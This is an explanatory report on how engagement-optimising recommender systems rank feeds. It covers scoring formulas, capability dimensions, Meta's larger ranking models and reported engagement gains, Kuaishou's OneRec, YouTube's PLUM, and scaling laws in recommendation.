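# How capable engagement-optimising recommender systems are, and whether their harms depend on it

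## How a feed is ranked, and what "capability" means

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees without searching for them. Such systems fill the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, and similar systems pick films on Netflix and products on Amazon. On the social platforms, they rank items mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement means any recorded action on an item, such as a click, like, reply, share or time spent watching.

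The first social networks did not use recommender systems. They used a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. That works until people follow more accounts than they have time to read. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Arvind Narayanan's 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites Instagram's report that its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds by 2016, just before it began ranking them. Twitter introduced a ranked feed the same year.

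Critics and regulators attribute several harms to feeds of this kind. People may use them compulsively, for longer than they want. Minors may suffer distress, either from the time they spend or from the content they see. Divisive or false posts may spread further because they draw replies and shares. Another concern is manipulation, meaning influence that works by exploiting or changing people in ways they would not endorse, rather than by giving them reasons. These harms may have different causes. A very strong model, a badly chosen target and an app with no natural stopping point could each produce some of them, and each would need a different remedy.

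### From opening the app to seeing a feed

When a person opens the app, the platform has about a second to choose a screenful of items from millions or billions. No company can run its best model on every item in that time, so platforms narrow the selection in stages, each with fewer items and more computation per item than the last. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together the usual sequence from company papers, journalism and leaked documents. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, in *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?*, describes much the same sequence.

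Automated filters first remove items that break the platform's rules and flag doubtful ones for lower placement. Candidate generation, also called retrieval, then narrows the remaining items to roughly 500. If a feed consists mostly of posts from followed accounts, the candidates are those accounts' recent posts. Other feeds need a fast, rough search, which usually relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a person or an item as a point in a space of perhaps a few hundred dimensions, arranged so that people are near the items they tend to like. Retrieval collects the items near the person's point. It can be imprecise because it doesn't have to put them in order.

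The ranking model does the computationally intensive work of estimating how likely a person is to like, reply to, share or finish watching each candidate item. Its inputs include the item's features and the context (device, location, what the person has just looked at), but past behaviour matters most, if only because there is so much data on it. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, and skips half the videos, leaves a record of more than half a million of them.

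A scoring formula then combines the predictions for each item into one number, and the platform sorts the items by that number. A last pass adjusts the list as a whole, because scoring items separately can easily produce a list of ten posts about the same quarrel. Instagram's Explore page, for example, penalises successive posts from one author. X's feed works in broadly the same way, and X describes its final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements. The platform logs what the person does next and uses the log as training data.

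### The scoring formula

In its simplest form the formula is a weighted sum:

S = Σ wₖ pₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability that the person takes action k on the item, and wₖ is the weight the company gives to that action. The ranking model supplies every pₖ but not the weights, which are usually set by people.

Suppose a recommender system is ranking three posts for someone's feed: a friend's holiday photograph, an argument about politics, and a guide to mending a bicycle. The figures below are invented.

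| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score if weights are 1, 1, 1 | Score if weights are 1, 10, 5 | Score if weights are 1, 1, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | **0.23** | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Argument | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.18 | **1.20** | 0.45 |
| Repair guide | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.48 | **0.69** |

With equal weights the photograph leads. If a comment counts ten times as much as a like and a share five times, the argument jumps to the top and the photograph drops to the bottom. Put the heavy weight on shares instead and the repair guide wins. The predictions are identical in all three cases. (Only the ratios between weights matter: doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves the order alone.)

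A better model can also reorder the feed. For example, a stronger model might predict that this person is much less likely to comment on politics, lowering the estimated chance of a comment on the argument from 0.10 to 0.02. With the middle set of weights, the argument's score would then fall from 1.20 to 0.40, putting it last. So you can't tell from a reordered feed alone whether the company changed its predictions or its weights.

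According to Thorburn and colleagues, some companies set the weights by hand, and some let an algorithm tune them toward an outcome that the formula does not contain, such as whether people come back. A weight may be negative, as for a tap on "See Fewer Posts Like This", and it may differ from person to person. Real formulas also include terms that don't measure engagement, such as a penalty for probable low-quality news. Companies also revise their formulas, as Facebook did between 2018 and 2020.

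### Model, objective and deployment

Three things can therefore vary more or less separately. One is the ranking model, which may predict well or badly. Another is the objective, which is what the system is built to maximise, as expressed by its training targets and scoring formula. YouTube changed its objective in 2012, when it stopped ranking by clicks and began ranking by expected watch time. It could have made that change without any advance in machine learning.

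The deployment is the product around the model: autoplay, endless scrolling, notifications, defaults, age rules and moderation. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) stress that the effects of social media depend on many such design decisions besides content selection, including how the app displays items and what controls it offers.

The three are not fully separate. If a designer enlarges the like button, people press it more readily and the model predicts more likes, but each like now signals less than it did, so the same weight on likes no longer has the same meaning. The model also learns only from behaviour that the existing product elicits. Still, the distinction is clear enough for asking which of the three a particular change mainly affects.

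### How the predictions came to be made

Amazon deployed the first widely known recommender in the late 1990s. Its method, collaborative filtering, uses the fact that people who bought one thing also bought another, and needs no information about what the things are.

In 2006 Netflix published 100 million ratings by half a million users and offered a million dollars for the most accurate predictor. The contest made a method called matrix factorisation well known. The ratings form a table with a row for each person and a column for each film, nearly all of it blank. Matrix factorisation searches for a short list of numbers for each person and each film, so that multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results comes close to the known ratings. The same calculation then predicts the missing ratings. In Narayanan's toy version, which uses videos, the two entries stand for "funny"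 and "informative". For a person who likes both, with the list (1, 1), a video that is both scores 2 and one that is only funny scores 1. With real data, the algorithm finds whatever dimensions reproduce the known ratings, without being given labels for them.

Those short lists are already embeddings. But Netflix then had only about 18,000 titles, and the calculation becomes intractable with billions of posts and new ones constantly arriving. Deep neural networks avoid this problem by computing embeddings from features of the person and the item. In the common "two-tower" design, one part of the network processes the person and another the item, and the two are trained together to estimate how likely the person is to click on or like the item. According to Meserole, every major platform now uses some form of deep learning for its feed.

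### Five dimensions of capability

That history is mostly one of better prediction, which is what people usually mean when they call a feed's algorithm powerful. But capability covers at least five abilities, and a system may be strong in one and weak in another.

Predictive accuracy is the easiest to measure. *Kunlun* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Meta's advertising models, measures it with normalised entropy, which is the model's average prediction error (its cross-entropy loss, which punishes confident mistakes heavily) divided by the error of a predictor that gives everybody the average rate. A value of 1 means the model does no better than that predictor, and 0 means its predictions are perfect. The paper uses normalised entropy rather than AUC, the common alternative, because AUC measures only whether the model ranks items in the right order, whereas normalised entropy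 also reflects calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates. Calibration also matters for the scoring formula, because doubling every predicted chance of a comment has the same effect on the feed as doubling the weight on comments.

Content understanding is a separate capability, and a recommender can do very well without it by using only data on who watched each video. For a long time, the "content" that platforms analysed was mainly titles and descriptions. But a new post has no viewing data yet, so the system has to rank it using its words, pictures and sound, or by guesswork.

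The planning horizon is how far ahead a system takes consequences into account. A model that predicts only the next action does not account for how a post affects what the person does next month. Reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to train a system to choose actions whose benefits may come later, can in principle extend the horizon. The obstacle is largely measurement. Companies judge changes by A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users a changed version and compare them with the rest, and few companies will wait six months for a result. Longer tests can give different results. Narayanan reports that Facebook found extra notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. In 2022, Stray and colleagues listed optimisation for long-term outcomes among the field's open problems.

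Speed of learning is how soon new evidence changes what a person sees. It includes how many swipes a new user must make before the feed suits them, and how quickly the system detects a change of mood within one session. Models also become outdated as the world changes, so platforms retrain them often.

Finally, a system that generates its own text or video is not limited to what other people have posted. The recommenders described so far are, so if nobody has made the video that would keep a given viewer watching longest, they cannot show it.

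Different harms depend on different capabilities. A platform can spread a divisive post widely with only moderate accuracy and a formula that favours comments. But a strategy of shifting one person's opinions step by step over several weeks would require a long planning horizon, which accuracy alone does not provide.

### Weak for one person, strong in aggregate

Narayanan uses the engagement rate, the likelihood that a person engages with a recommended post, to assess how accurate the predictions are. He puts it below 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok. The essay dates from March 2023, and its TikTok figure is based on the analytics firm Socialinsider's September 2022 study of 616,409 videos.

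The same firm's newer report, *2026 Social Media Benchmarks* (Cucu, 2026), analysed 70 million posts and gives 2025 rates of 3.70% on TikTok, 0.48% on Instagram, 0.15% on Facebook and 0.12% on X. By October 2026 the firm's latest quarterly rates were lower still, at 2.50%, 0.45%, 0.13% and 0.10%, according to IQFluence's *Social Media Benchmarks 2026 for Influencer Campaigns*.

But the quarterly figures describe brand accounts, and they divide engagement by the number of followers. They therefore include followers who never saw the post and likes from people who don't follow the account, so they don't measure how likely a person is to respond to something on the screen. The firm's other columns can't be used to calculate that likelihood either, because dividing Cucu's average TikTok likes by average views implies that more than half of all views end in a like, which is hardly credible.

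Logs of what people were shown are better evidence. *VK-LSVD* (Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues, 2026) released six months of records from the short-video service of VK, a Russian social network, covering 40.8 billion showings to 10 million users. About 2.9% of showings led to a like, 1.2% to opening the comments and 0.6% to a share. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2023) used the viewing histories of 347 paid volunteers, which contained 9.2 million views between 2020 and early 2022. The volunteers watched 45% of videos to the end and abandoned 24% before a fifth had played. Over their first 120 active days, the share of videos they liked from accounts they did not follow rose from 6% to 12%, while the share they finished hardly changed. The sample is not typical (about half the volunteers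 lived in Africa), but the results show how much an "engagement rate" depends on which action is counted.

These rates are also a poor measure of the models' accuracy, because if a person likes three videos in a hundred, a model that predicts a 3% chance of a like each time is not mistaken. A more direct test is to have a model predict which item comes next. *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (Xu, Ding and Li, 2026) tested 18 published models this way on 11 public datasets. On the largest set of film ratings, the best model predicted the next film correctly 4.8% of the time and had it among its top 20 predictions 28.7% of the time. With 25,732 films to choose from, the first figure is over a thousand times better than chance. Platforms have far richer data, so their systems may well do better.

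No model can remove the shortfall entirely. If the most likely next choice, given everything on record, has a probability of 10%, no algorithm using that record can be right more than 10% of the time. More information about the person can raise that limit. Xu and colleagues also prove that when the uncertainty is equivalent to an even choice among M items, the best possible guess has at least a 1 in M chance of being right. Their estimates suggest that people who like obscure items are harder to predict than people who stick to popular ones.

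Even so, these predictions can be very precise in aggregate. Suppose the model gives each of a million people a 3% chance of liking a video, the estimate is sound, and they act independently. The best guess for any one person is "no like", and the model cannot pick out the exceptions. Across the million, though, the expected total is 30,000 likes, give or take a few hundred. If an improved ranking raises the chance to 3.3%, no user could notice, yet the platform collects 3,000 more likes, far more than luck would explain. A feed can therefore shift what a population sees and does while remaining a poor predictor of what any one person wants. Poor guesses are also only a minor inconvenience to the user, who can swipe past them.

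*On the Factory Floor* (2022), a case study of a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements, points out that standard training makes predictions correct on average across a dataset but often leaves errors on individual examples. A company also can't use a reliable average over many showings to tell which post will become popular. In 2016, Travis Martin and colleagues tried to predict how often people would retweet a given tweet. Their best model, in Narayanan's summary, explained no more than half of the variation. It did hardly better than a model that used only information about who had posted the tweet.

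## Meta's larger ranking models and what they gained, 2024 to 2026

Meta's audience is so large that a gain too small for any one user to notice can be worth a great deal to the company. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that 3.6 billion people used at least one of its apps each day. Since 2024 the company has sought such gains largely by building bigger ranking models and giving them longer records of what each person has done. Most of the published results come from these quarterly calls, where executives choose what to report, and much of the technical detail is about advertisements rather than posts.

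### From totals to sequences

Older ranking models relied largely on summary figures, such as how many cooking videos a person had liked in the past month. Engineers computed thousands of these figures and gave them to the model along with facts about the candidate post. Such totals don't record the order of events. Someone who watched twenty football clips and then twenty clips about knee injuries has the same totals as someone who watched them in the reverse order, though their histories suggest they want different things next.

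In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), Jiaqi Zhai and colleagues at Meta proposed giving the model each person's history itself, as one long sequence of items and actions (a video, finished; a photograph, liked). They trained the model to predict what comes next, much as a language model predicts the next word. When a candidate post is placed at the end of the sequence, the model estimates which actions will follow it, and these estimates are the pₖ in the scoring formula.

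Their network, HSTU (short for hierarchical sequential transduction units), is a variant of the transformer, the design behind chatbots. For each event in a sequence, a transformer computes how relevant the other events are and mixes in information from them accordingly, a process called attention. The standard version rescales the relevance scores so that they add up to one. This works well for sentences, but it can make five cooking videos look much like fifty, because the result is an average either way. HSTU omits the rescaling, which preserves information about how strong an interest is.

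Long histories take a lot of computation, because a model that compares every event with every other needs about a million comparisons for 1,000 events and four million for 2,000. On histories of 8,192 events, Zhai and colleagues made HSTU between 5 and 15 times faster than a well-optimised transformer. They saved more computation by processing a person's history once and reusing the result for many candidates. In A/B tests, their system raised Meta's main engagement metric by 12.4% and a consumption metric by 4.4% over the existing model. They also found that quality improved predictably with training computation over a thousandfold range. Other companies have since reported similar scaling laws for their own recommenders.

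Meta has kept lengthening the histories its models use. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said in Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026) that a simpler ranking architecture had let the models for Reels, Instagram's short videos, use more of a person's history. In Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), she said that during that quarter the company had doubled the length of the sequences it used for training on Instagram and added more detail about each action. She did not name the architectures, so these calls don't establish how much of HSTU Meta still uses.

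### GEM and the models that serve ads

An ad model estimates how likely a person is to click an ad or "convert", meaning do what the advertiser wants, such as buy something or install an app. It does not choose posts or Reels, so a gain in conversions is no evidence that the feed's ranking has improved. But predicting how people will respond to posts is much the same problem, and Meta is developing foundation models (large general models that other systems build on) for both ads and posts.

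GEM, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model, is Meta's large foundation model for ads. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta doubled the number of graphics processors it used to train GEM. GEM does not usually pick the ads people see. Li said its size and complexity would make it too expensive to run for each request, so Meta uses it to transfer knowledge to smaller models, which pick the ads when someone opens the app.

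This kind of transfer is usually called distillation. Ordinary training data record only whether a person clicked. Suppose one kind of person has a 4% chance of clicking an ad and another has a 1% chance. Nearly every record for both is a non-click, so a small model needs a great many records to tell the two apart. A large model that has already learned the difference can add its estimate, 0.04 or 0.01, to each record. The small model then trains to match those estimates as well as the actual clicks, so it learns more from each example. Running the small model takes no more computation than before.

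According to Li, GEM's improvements and a new sequence architecture together raised ad clicks on Facebook by 3.5% and conversions on Instagram by more than 1% that quarter. Meta's *2026* (2026), a post on its website, adds that the ad models had begun to use more data on how people engage with ordinary Instagram posts. Two quarters later, Meta reported that GEM, sequence learning and new models of users' interests had together raised clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and conversions there by 15.7%. Outsiders can't tell from these figures how much GEM contributed.

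Meta also runs a much larger model live by using it selectively. In the second half of 2025, it began to introduce its Adaptive Ranking Model for ads, which sends a request to a more computationally demanding model when it estimates a higher probability of conversion. For example, it might use the larger model for someone who seems about to buy running shoes and a smaller one for someone scrolling idly. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta extended the system to purchases and other conversions that happen outside its apps. Li said this raised conversion rates by 1.6% across the main parts of Facebook and Instagram.

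### What a trillion parameters means here

Li called the adaptive model "LLM-scale" (LLM stands for large language model). Meta disclosed in 2026 that the model has about a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. HSTU's largest version had 1.5 trillion. These counts are not comparable with a chatbot's, because lookup tables can make up much of a recommender.

Such a table has a row for each account, post, page or product the model tracks, and the row holds its embedding. Five billion rows of 200 numbers each make a trillion parameters. To score one ad for one person, the system fetches only the rows it needs. If the person's history has 2,000 events, with one row per event, the system fetches 400,000 numbers, or one in every 2.5 million. The other rows stay in memory and need no computation. A separate network, which may be far smaller than the tables, combines the fetched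 rows into a prediction.

A chatbot also has a lookup table, with a row for each word fragment, but most of its parameters are in the network that does the computing. A "dense" language model uses practically all of that network to produce every word. Many newer chatbots use only part of it at a time, though that part can still have billions of parameters.

The rows also hold a different kind of knowledge from a chatbot's. A row may reflect that followers of a certain account tend to like a certain band, without representing anything about music. So enlarging the tables mostly lets a recommender store more detail about particular accounts and items, rather than follow or write an argument as a chatbot can. Comparing the two kinds of system would require knowing how much computation each performs per prediction and what it learned from.

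### Language models that read posts

Meta uses language models like those behind chatbots to work out what posts are about. By July 2026, Li said, a language model was analysing every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram on dimensions "from topics to tone". Meta can use the results in ranking, in recommendation more generally and in enforcing its content rules. It was working to cover more of Facebook and had begun using Muse, its newest family of models, to classify and summarise videos.

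These labels help most with new posts, which have no viewing data yet. A label such as "bicycle repair, calm, instructional" can match a video posted a minute ago with people who watch repair guides. Labels can also add detail to the histories. A sequence model can learn more from "watched 40 seconds of a calm repair lesson" than from "watched item 8831 for 40 seconds". Li told an analyst that Meta was adding this sort of detail to its records of past interactions.

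In all of this, the language model describes the posts, and a conventional ranking model still orders them. Zuckerberg made a broader claim on the April 2026 call, contrasting "statistical patterns" of engagement with a new "first-principles understanding" of what people care about. That understanding is mostly a goal. Li said on the same call that Meta would spend the year validating designs for recommenders based on language models and scale them up in future years. By July, Meta had reached what she called a first research milestone, after it continued to train a large model on recommendation data and saw "healthy scaling laws".

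Meta's advertising systems are further along. In the second quarter of 2026 the company introduced the Meta Generative Recommender, which predicts the best ad for a person directly instead of scoring every possible ad. It also deployed its first generative model for ad retrieval that quarter. Early pilots that used language models to understand users' preferences produced a 1% increase in one kind of conversion on Instagram, actions inside advertisers' apps.

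Li said that Meta also uses agents built on language models to evaluate content quality, detect trends and test ranking changes, and that the number of releases from these agents grew in the first half of 2026. If ranking improves mainly through many small releases, experiments that take less work could speed up progress even if no single model became much stronger.

### The reported gains, quarter by quarter

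Some of the figures from Meta's earnings calls are lifts and others are year-on-year growth, so they can't all be compared directly. A lift is the difference a change makes at a given time. In an A/B test, for example, people with the new ranking might watch 4% more than people with the old one. Year-on-year growth compares everyone's use now with everyone's use twelve months ago, so it also reflects anything else that changed during the year.

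The table starts with Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). Its last row relies on Hutchinson's *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth* (2026), which quotes Li's remarks from the October 2026 call.

| Quarter | Gains Meta credited to its own changes | Overall growth, from all causes |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | Time on Facebook up 5%; on Threads up 10% | Instagram video time up over 30% in a year |
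| Q4 2025 | Views of Facebook feed and video posts up 7%; time on Threads up 20% | US Reels watch time on Instagram up over 30% in a year |
| Q1 2026 | Instagram Reels time up 10%; Facebook video time in the US and Canada up 9% | Facebook video time up over 8% on the previous quarter |
| Q2 2026 | Instagram sessions up 0.15%, from one Reels ranking release | Instagram time up by double digits in a year; Facebook video time up 9% |
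| Q3 2026 | Instagram Reels time up over 4% | Time per Instagram user at a record high |

Li did not describe the experiments behind the middle column. When she said that a release "drove" a gain, she probably meant that an A/B test showed it, but some entries combine ranking with other work. On the January 2026 call she attributed the 7% lift to "ranking and product efforts", whereas Meta credited ranking improvements alone in a post the same month.

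The figures in the right-hand column reflect much more than ranking. As an invented example, suppose that over a year an app gains 5% more viewers, new features make each of them watch 8% longer, and better ranking adds another 15%. Total watch time then rises by 30%, since 1.05 × 1.08 × 1.15 = 1.30, although ranking alone would have added only half as much. Instagram had other sources of growth like these. It passed two billion daily users between the January and July calls, and Li said that AI dubbing, which lets people watch videos made in other languages, was adding to time spent on the app. The actual 30% figure is therefore weak evidence about the ranking model, and the 10% lift in Reels time in early 2026 is considerably better evidence.

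Even an accurately measured gain can overstate the effect on the whole app if it covers only one part. A person who spends ten more minutes on Reels may spend seven fewer on the rest of Instagram.

### How small lifts accumulate

The 0.15% in the table is much smaller than the other figures, but Meta called the release behind it the largest single ranking improvement it had yet shipped on Reels. The release combined faster computation with a new architecture that draws on deeper user history. The figure counts sessions, or visits to the app, which are harder to increase than minutes. A better feed can easily keep someone watching, but it only produces another visit if it affects what the person does after putting the phone down.

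Suppose each of Instagram's two billion daily users opens the app ten times a day. A rise of 0.15% would then add 30 million visits a day, or about one extra visit per user every 67 days.

Successive lifts multiply. If releases raise a metric by g₁, g₂ and so on, and each effect lasts and is independent of the others, the total gain is

G = (1 + g₁)(1 + g₂) … (1 + gₙ) − 1

It would take 64 releases, each raising sessions by 0.15%, to raise sessions by 10%. The two Reels lifts of 2026, 10% and then 4%, would compound to 14.4%.

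In practice, these conditions rarely hold. Two changes may capture the same spare minutes and so together gain less than the formula predicts. The appeal of a new ranking may wear off. Companies also ship the changes that did best in tests, which tend to include some that did well by luck and whose measured lifts are therefore too high.

According to Li, ranking changes in the first quarter of 2026 alone raised video watch time on Facebook in North America by 9%. In the second quarter, video time there was just over 10% higher than a year earlier. If the two figures measure the same thing, all the other changes that year, including new features and three more quarters of ranking work, added a net gain of only a percentage point or two. Either the other gains were small, or some of them faded, or people would have watched less Facebook video without them. Meta competes with TikTok and YouTube,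 so it may need repeated improvements just to keep its audience steady, even though each one shows a gain in A/B tests.

A long-running holdout would measure the total directly. Meta would keep a small, randomly chosen group on last year's system and compare it with everyone else. Zuckerberg and Li gave no such figure in their prepared remarks in January, April or July 2026.

Zuckerberg and Li predicted further gains. Zuckerberg said in April that Meta was seeing "an increasing return" on its work to improve engagement, and Li saw room for improvement into 2027. The table supports continued progress but doesn't show acceleration, since the lift in Reels time was 10% in the first quarter of 2026 and a little over 4% in the third.

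### Which abilities have improved

Predictive accuracy has very probably risen, but the calls are only indirect evidence of this. Meta's executives report time, visits and conversions rather than normalised entropy, and those can also rise when the company changes what it trains the model to predict. Part of the 4% lift in late 2026 came from what Li, quoted by Hutchinson, called "richer watch time signals", which could mean a better input, a new training target or both. Longer histories and larger models are still the most likely main cause, because Zhai and colleagues had already measured gains from them in controlled tests.

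The largest qualitative change is in content understanding. The system once relied mainly on titles, descriptions and viewing patterns, but it now has a language model's analysis of each public Instagram post. It is less clear how much this has improved the feed, because Li gave no separate figure for the gain.

The system also picks up new posts faster. Same-day posts made up more than 30% of recommended Reels on Instagram and Facebook in early 2026, over twice the share of a year earlier. By the third quarter, almost 45% of recommended Reels on Instagram were less than a day old, an increase of more than 11 percentage points in three months. Li credited faster indexing and better models of new videos. To recommend a post this early without annoying people, a model must estimate its appeal from little evidence. But a company can also raise the share of new posts by giving them a bonus in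 the scoring formula. The figures also show only how fast the system learns about posts, not how fast it detects changes in a person's mood or interests.

The planning horizon has lengthened a little, from one video to a run of videos, probably within a single sitting. Li said in October that an upgraded architecture ranks sequences of Reels together instead of evaluating each one independently. Such a model can take into account that a third video about the same quarrel will bore someone who has just seen two, or that a short joke may appeal after a long documentary. Nothing in these disclosures shows a model that plans over weeks or tries to change what a person will want later. Meta does value return visits, as its session figures show, but engineers can favour them without long-term planning by keeping whichever version of the ranking does best in a test.

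Zuckerberg said in July that Meta's image- and video-generation models would add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to what its apps can recommend. The lifts in the table come from selecting better among existing posts.

None of these measures shows whether people wanted to spend the additional time. Li cited reshares and time spent as strong indicators that the ranking was matching content to people better. They may be, but time spent also rises when someone stays up scrolling an hour later than they intended. Meta has started to let people describe what they want in their own words, through Instagram's "Your Algo" page and Facebook's "Shape Your Feed". Li reported early retention of over 80% among people who used the Facebook tool, but didn't say how many people that was.

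## Generative recommenders and their scaling laws

A conventional feed passes items through retrieval, ranking and a final adjustment, with different models at each stage. A generative recommender replaces some or all of those stages with one model that produces the identifier of the next video, much as a chatbot produces the next word. Despite the name, it can recommend only videos that people have already uploaded.

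OneRec, from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, is one of the best-documented systems. The company's main app and a lighter version, Kuaishou Lite, have 400 million daily users. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), OneRec was handling about a quarter of requests on these apps by mid-2025.

### How OneRec picks a video

A language model builds sentences from a fixed vocabulary of word fragments. Kuaishou has billions of videos and constantly gets more, so giving each one its own vocabulary entry is impractical. OneRec gives each video a semantic ID, a sequence of three codes that reflects what the video contains. Each code has 8,192 possible values, which allows about 550 billion combinations.

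To compute the codes, OneRec first turns a video's caption, speech, on-screen text, cover image and five frames into an embedding. Kuaishou trains these embeddings so that videos with similar audiences lie near each other. An algorithm then sorts the embeddings into 8,192 clusters, and the number of a video's cluster becomes its first code. The cluster's centre only roughly matches the video's embedding, so the algorithm subtracts it and sorts the remainders into another 8,192 clusters, which gives the second code. A third round gives the third code, and each code makes the match more precise, as each further digit does for a number.

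Two videos about mending bicycles may therefore share their first one or two codes, and what the model learns from one helps it recommend the other. This is most useful for new uploads. *Beyond Item IDs* (2026) reports A/B tests on a major short-video platform in which replacing the arbitrary video numbers in people's histories with semantic IDs raised "satisfied views" of recent uploads by 6.81%.

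OneRec's picture of a viewer consists of basic facts such as age, the latest 20 videos, 256 videos that the person responded to strongly, and a condensed record of up to 100,000 older ones. The entries include details such as how long the person watched. One half of the network, the encoder, converts all this into a list of embeddings. The other half, the decoder, uses them to predict the three codes of the next video in order:

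P(video) = P(s₁ | history) × P(s₂ | history, s₁) × P(s₃ | history, s₁, s₂)

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the codes, and the vertical bar means "given". The first code determines the broad kind of video, and the later codes add the details. A procedure called beam search keeps many promising partial sequences at each step, so the final candidates need not all start with the most likely first code. OneRec finishes with 512 candidates.

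### The reward model

A model trained only in this way imitates. Its training records consist of videos that Kuaishou's older recommender chose to show, so a perfect imitator would inherit that recommender's habits. Kuaishou therefore adds reinforcement learning. For a random 1% of users, the model generates 512 videos per person, and a separate reward model gives each video a score, rᵢ. Training then relies on the video's "advantage":

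Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Videos that score above the average for that person become more likely, and the rest become less likely.

The reward model, a neural network, does the job of the scoring formula by combining predictions of clicks, long views, likes and other actions into one number. It can combine them differently for different people. Kuaishou's engineers still choose how heavily each action counts when they train the model, so people set the objective here too.

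As a side effect of reinforcement learning, more than half of the code sequences the model generated no longer matched any real video. The engineers added a second reward for valid codes, which raised the valid share to 95%.

In a week-long A/B test, OneRec's generator alone roughly matched the whole older system. Time in the app rose by 0.01% on Kuaishou and 0.06% on Kuaishou Lite, while likes and follows fell by 2% to 3%. When the reward model picked the best of the generator's candidates, time rose by 0.54% and 1.24%, and likes and follows rose as well. The advantage over the old system therefore came largely from using the reward model to choose among candidates. The generator itself matched a complicated pipeline at a lower cost. Kuaishou puts OneRec's operating cost at 10.6% of the older system's.

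### Building on a language model

YouTube's generator starts from a language model, unlike OneRec's. In *PLUM*, He, Heldt and colleagues (2025) added semantic IDs to the vocabulary of a version of Gemini, Google's large language model. They then trained it further on an equal mix of watch histories and text about videos, such as statements linking a video's ID to its title. Finally, they trained it to produce the ID of the next video a person clicked, favouring clicks that scored well on a handcrafted reward. PLUM only retrieves videos, and other models still rank them.

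Most of the benefit evidently came from YouTube's own data rather than from Gemini's knowledge of the world. He et al. measured how often the right video was among the model's first ten guesses. Without the continued training, starting from Gemini rather than from random values raised the rate from 19% to 23%. With the continued training, the rate rose only from 27% to 28%.

In live tests, the researchers added PLUM's candidates to the existing pool and compared the result with adding the same number from YouTube's best existing retrieval model. PLUM's additions raised views by 0.80% for long videos and 0.39% for Shorts, YouTube's short videos. PLUM also recommended a much wider range of videos, with 95% of its recommendations spread across 2.6 times as many long videos as the existing model's, and 13 times as many Shorts.

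### The form of a scaling law

A scaling law relates a model's error to the resources that went into it. For OneRec's successor, the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) gives

L(N) = E + A / N^α

The horizontal axis shows the number of parameters, N. The vertical axis shows the loss, L, which is higher when the model gives the correct codes a lower probability. The loss falls towards E as the model grows, and A and α determine how far above E it starts and how fast it falls. For a fixed amount of training data, Kuaishou's fitted values are E = 3.13, A = 3,660 and α = 0.489.

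The loss fell from 3.57 with 0.1 billion parameters to 3.19 with 8 billion. Since L is an average over three codes, the typical probability the model gave to the right video's ID rose from about 1 in 45,000 to 1 in 14,000. That is a large improvement, but the curve is already flattening. By the same formula, increasing the parameters from 8 billion to 80 billion would lower the loss by only another 0.04. More training data might lower the floor.

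Other researchers put data or computation on the horizontal axis, or fit several quantities at once. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, use

Loss = a N^b D^c

where D is the amount of training data and the exponents b and c are negative. Their work covers more than 40 changes to three families of recommenders. The researchers call each change a "feature", whether it is a new optimiser, an extra layer or added information about film genres. The same form of curve fitted almost every variant closely, though each needed its own values of a, b and c. Even changes that made a model worse did so predictably.

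Researchers can use scaling laws to forecast the results of a large training run from several small ones. A single small run can be misleading. For example, genre information made one recommender built on a language model worse when there was little training data and better when there was more. Forecasts from several runs can also fail. The results of a language model with only half a billion parameters no longer followed a power law when the researchers gave it genre information.

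Unlike Kuaishou's formula, this one has no floor, so it implies that error can approach zero. That can't be right for human choices, because no one could fully predict them from any record. The formula closely fits results on public datasets of ad clicks and film ratings, which is good evidence that it holds within the range tested but not far beyond it.

Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Scaling*, tried such forecasts on two of Meta's industrial ranking models, using 79% to 88% less computation than full training runs. On the smaller model, they correctly ranked all six changes whose effects were larger than random variation. They measured these effects by normalised entropy and left effects on users' behaviour to future work.

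### What larger models gained

Netflix's study separates the effect of size from other changes more carefully than most. Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, enlarged the backbone, the part of the network that processes a person's history, from 2 million to 1 billion parameters. They kept the data and everything else in the model fixed. Their measure takes the position of the right title in the model's list and averages one divided by that position, so first place scores 1 and fourth place 0.25. They fitted

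P(N) = P₀ − (N / N₀)^−a

Here P is the score and P₀ is the ceiling it approaches. The ceiling was about 0.31 for tasks that depend on long-term taste, 0.60 for short-term engagement, and close to the maximum of 1 for tasks driven by timing or availability. On short-term engagement, the largest models had nearly reached the ceiling, so making them larger would add little unless Netflix also changed the training target or the way it delivers recommendations. Predictions of long-term taste were less accurate but had more room to improve.

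Netflix then ran the billion-parameter model for a week on requests from a million users, without showing them its recommendations. It scored 22.5% higher than the 2-million-parameter model on long-term taste, 11.3% higher on short-term engagement and 7.4% higher on timing. The larger model also had a new training target and a better way of handling new titles, so these gains are not due to size alone. In a separate comparison that simulated recommendations computed two days in advance, the new target alone raised scores by 22% to 28%.

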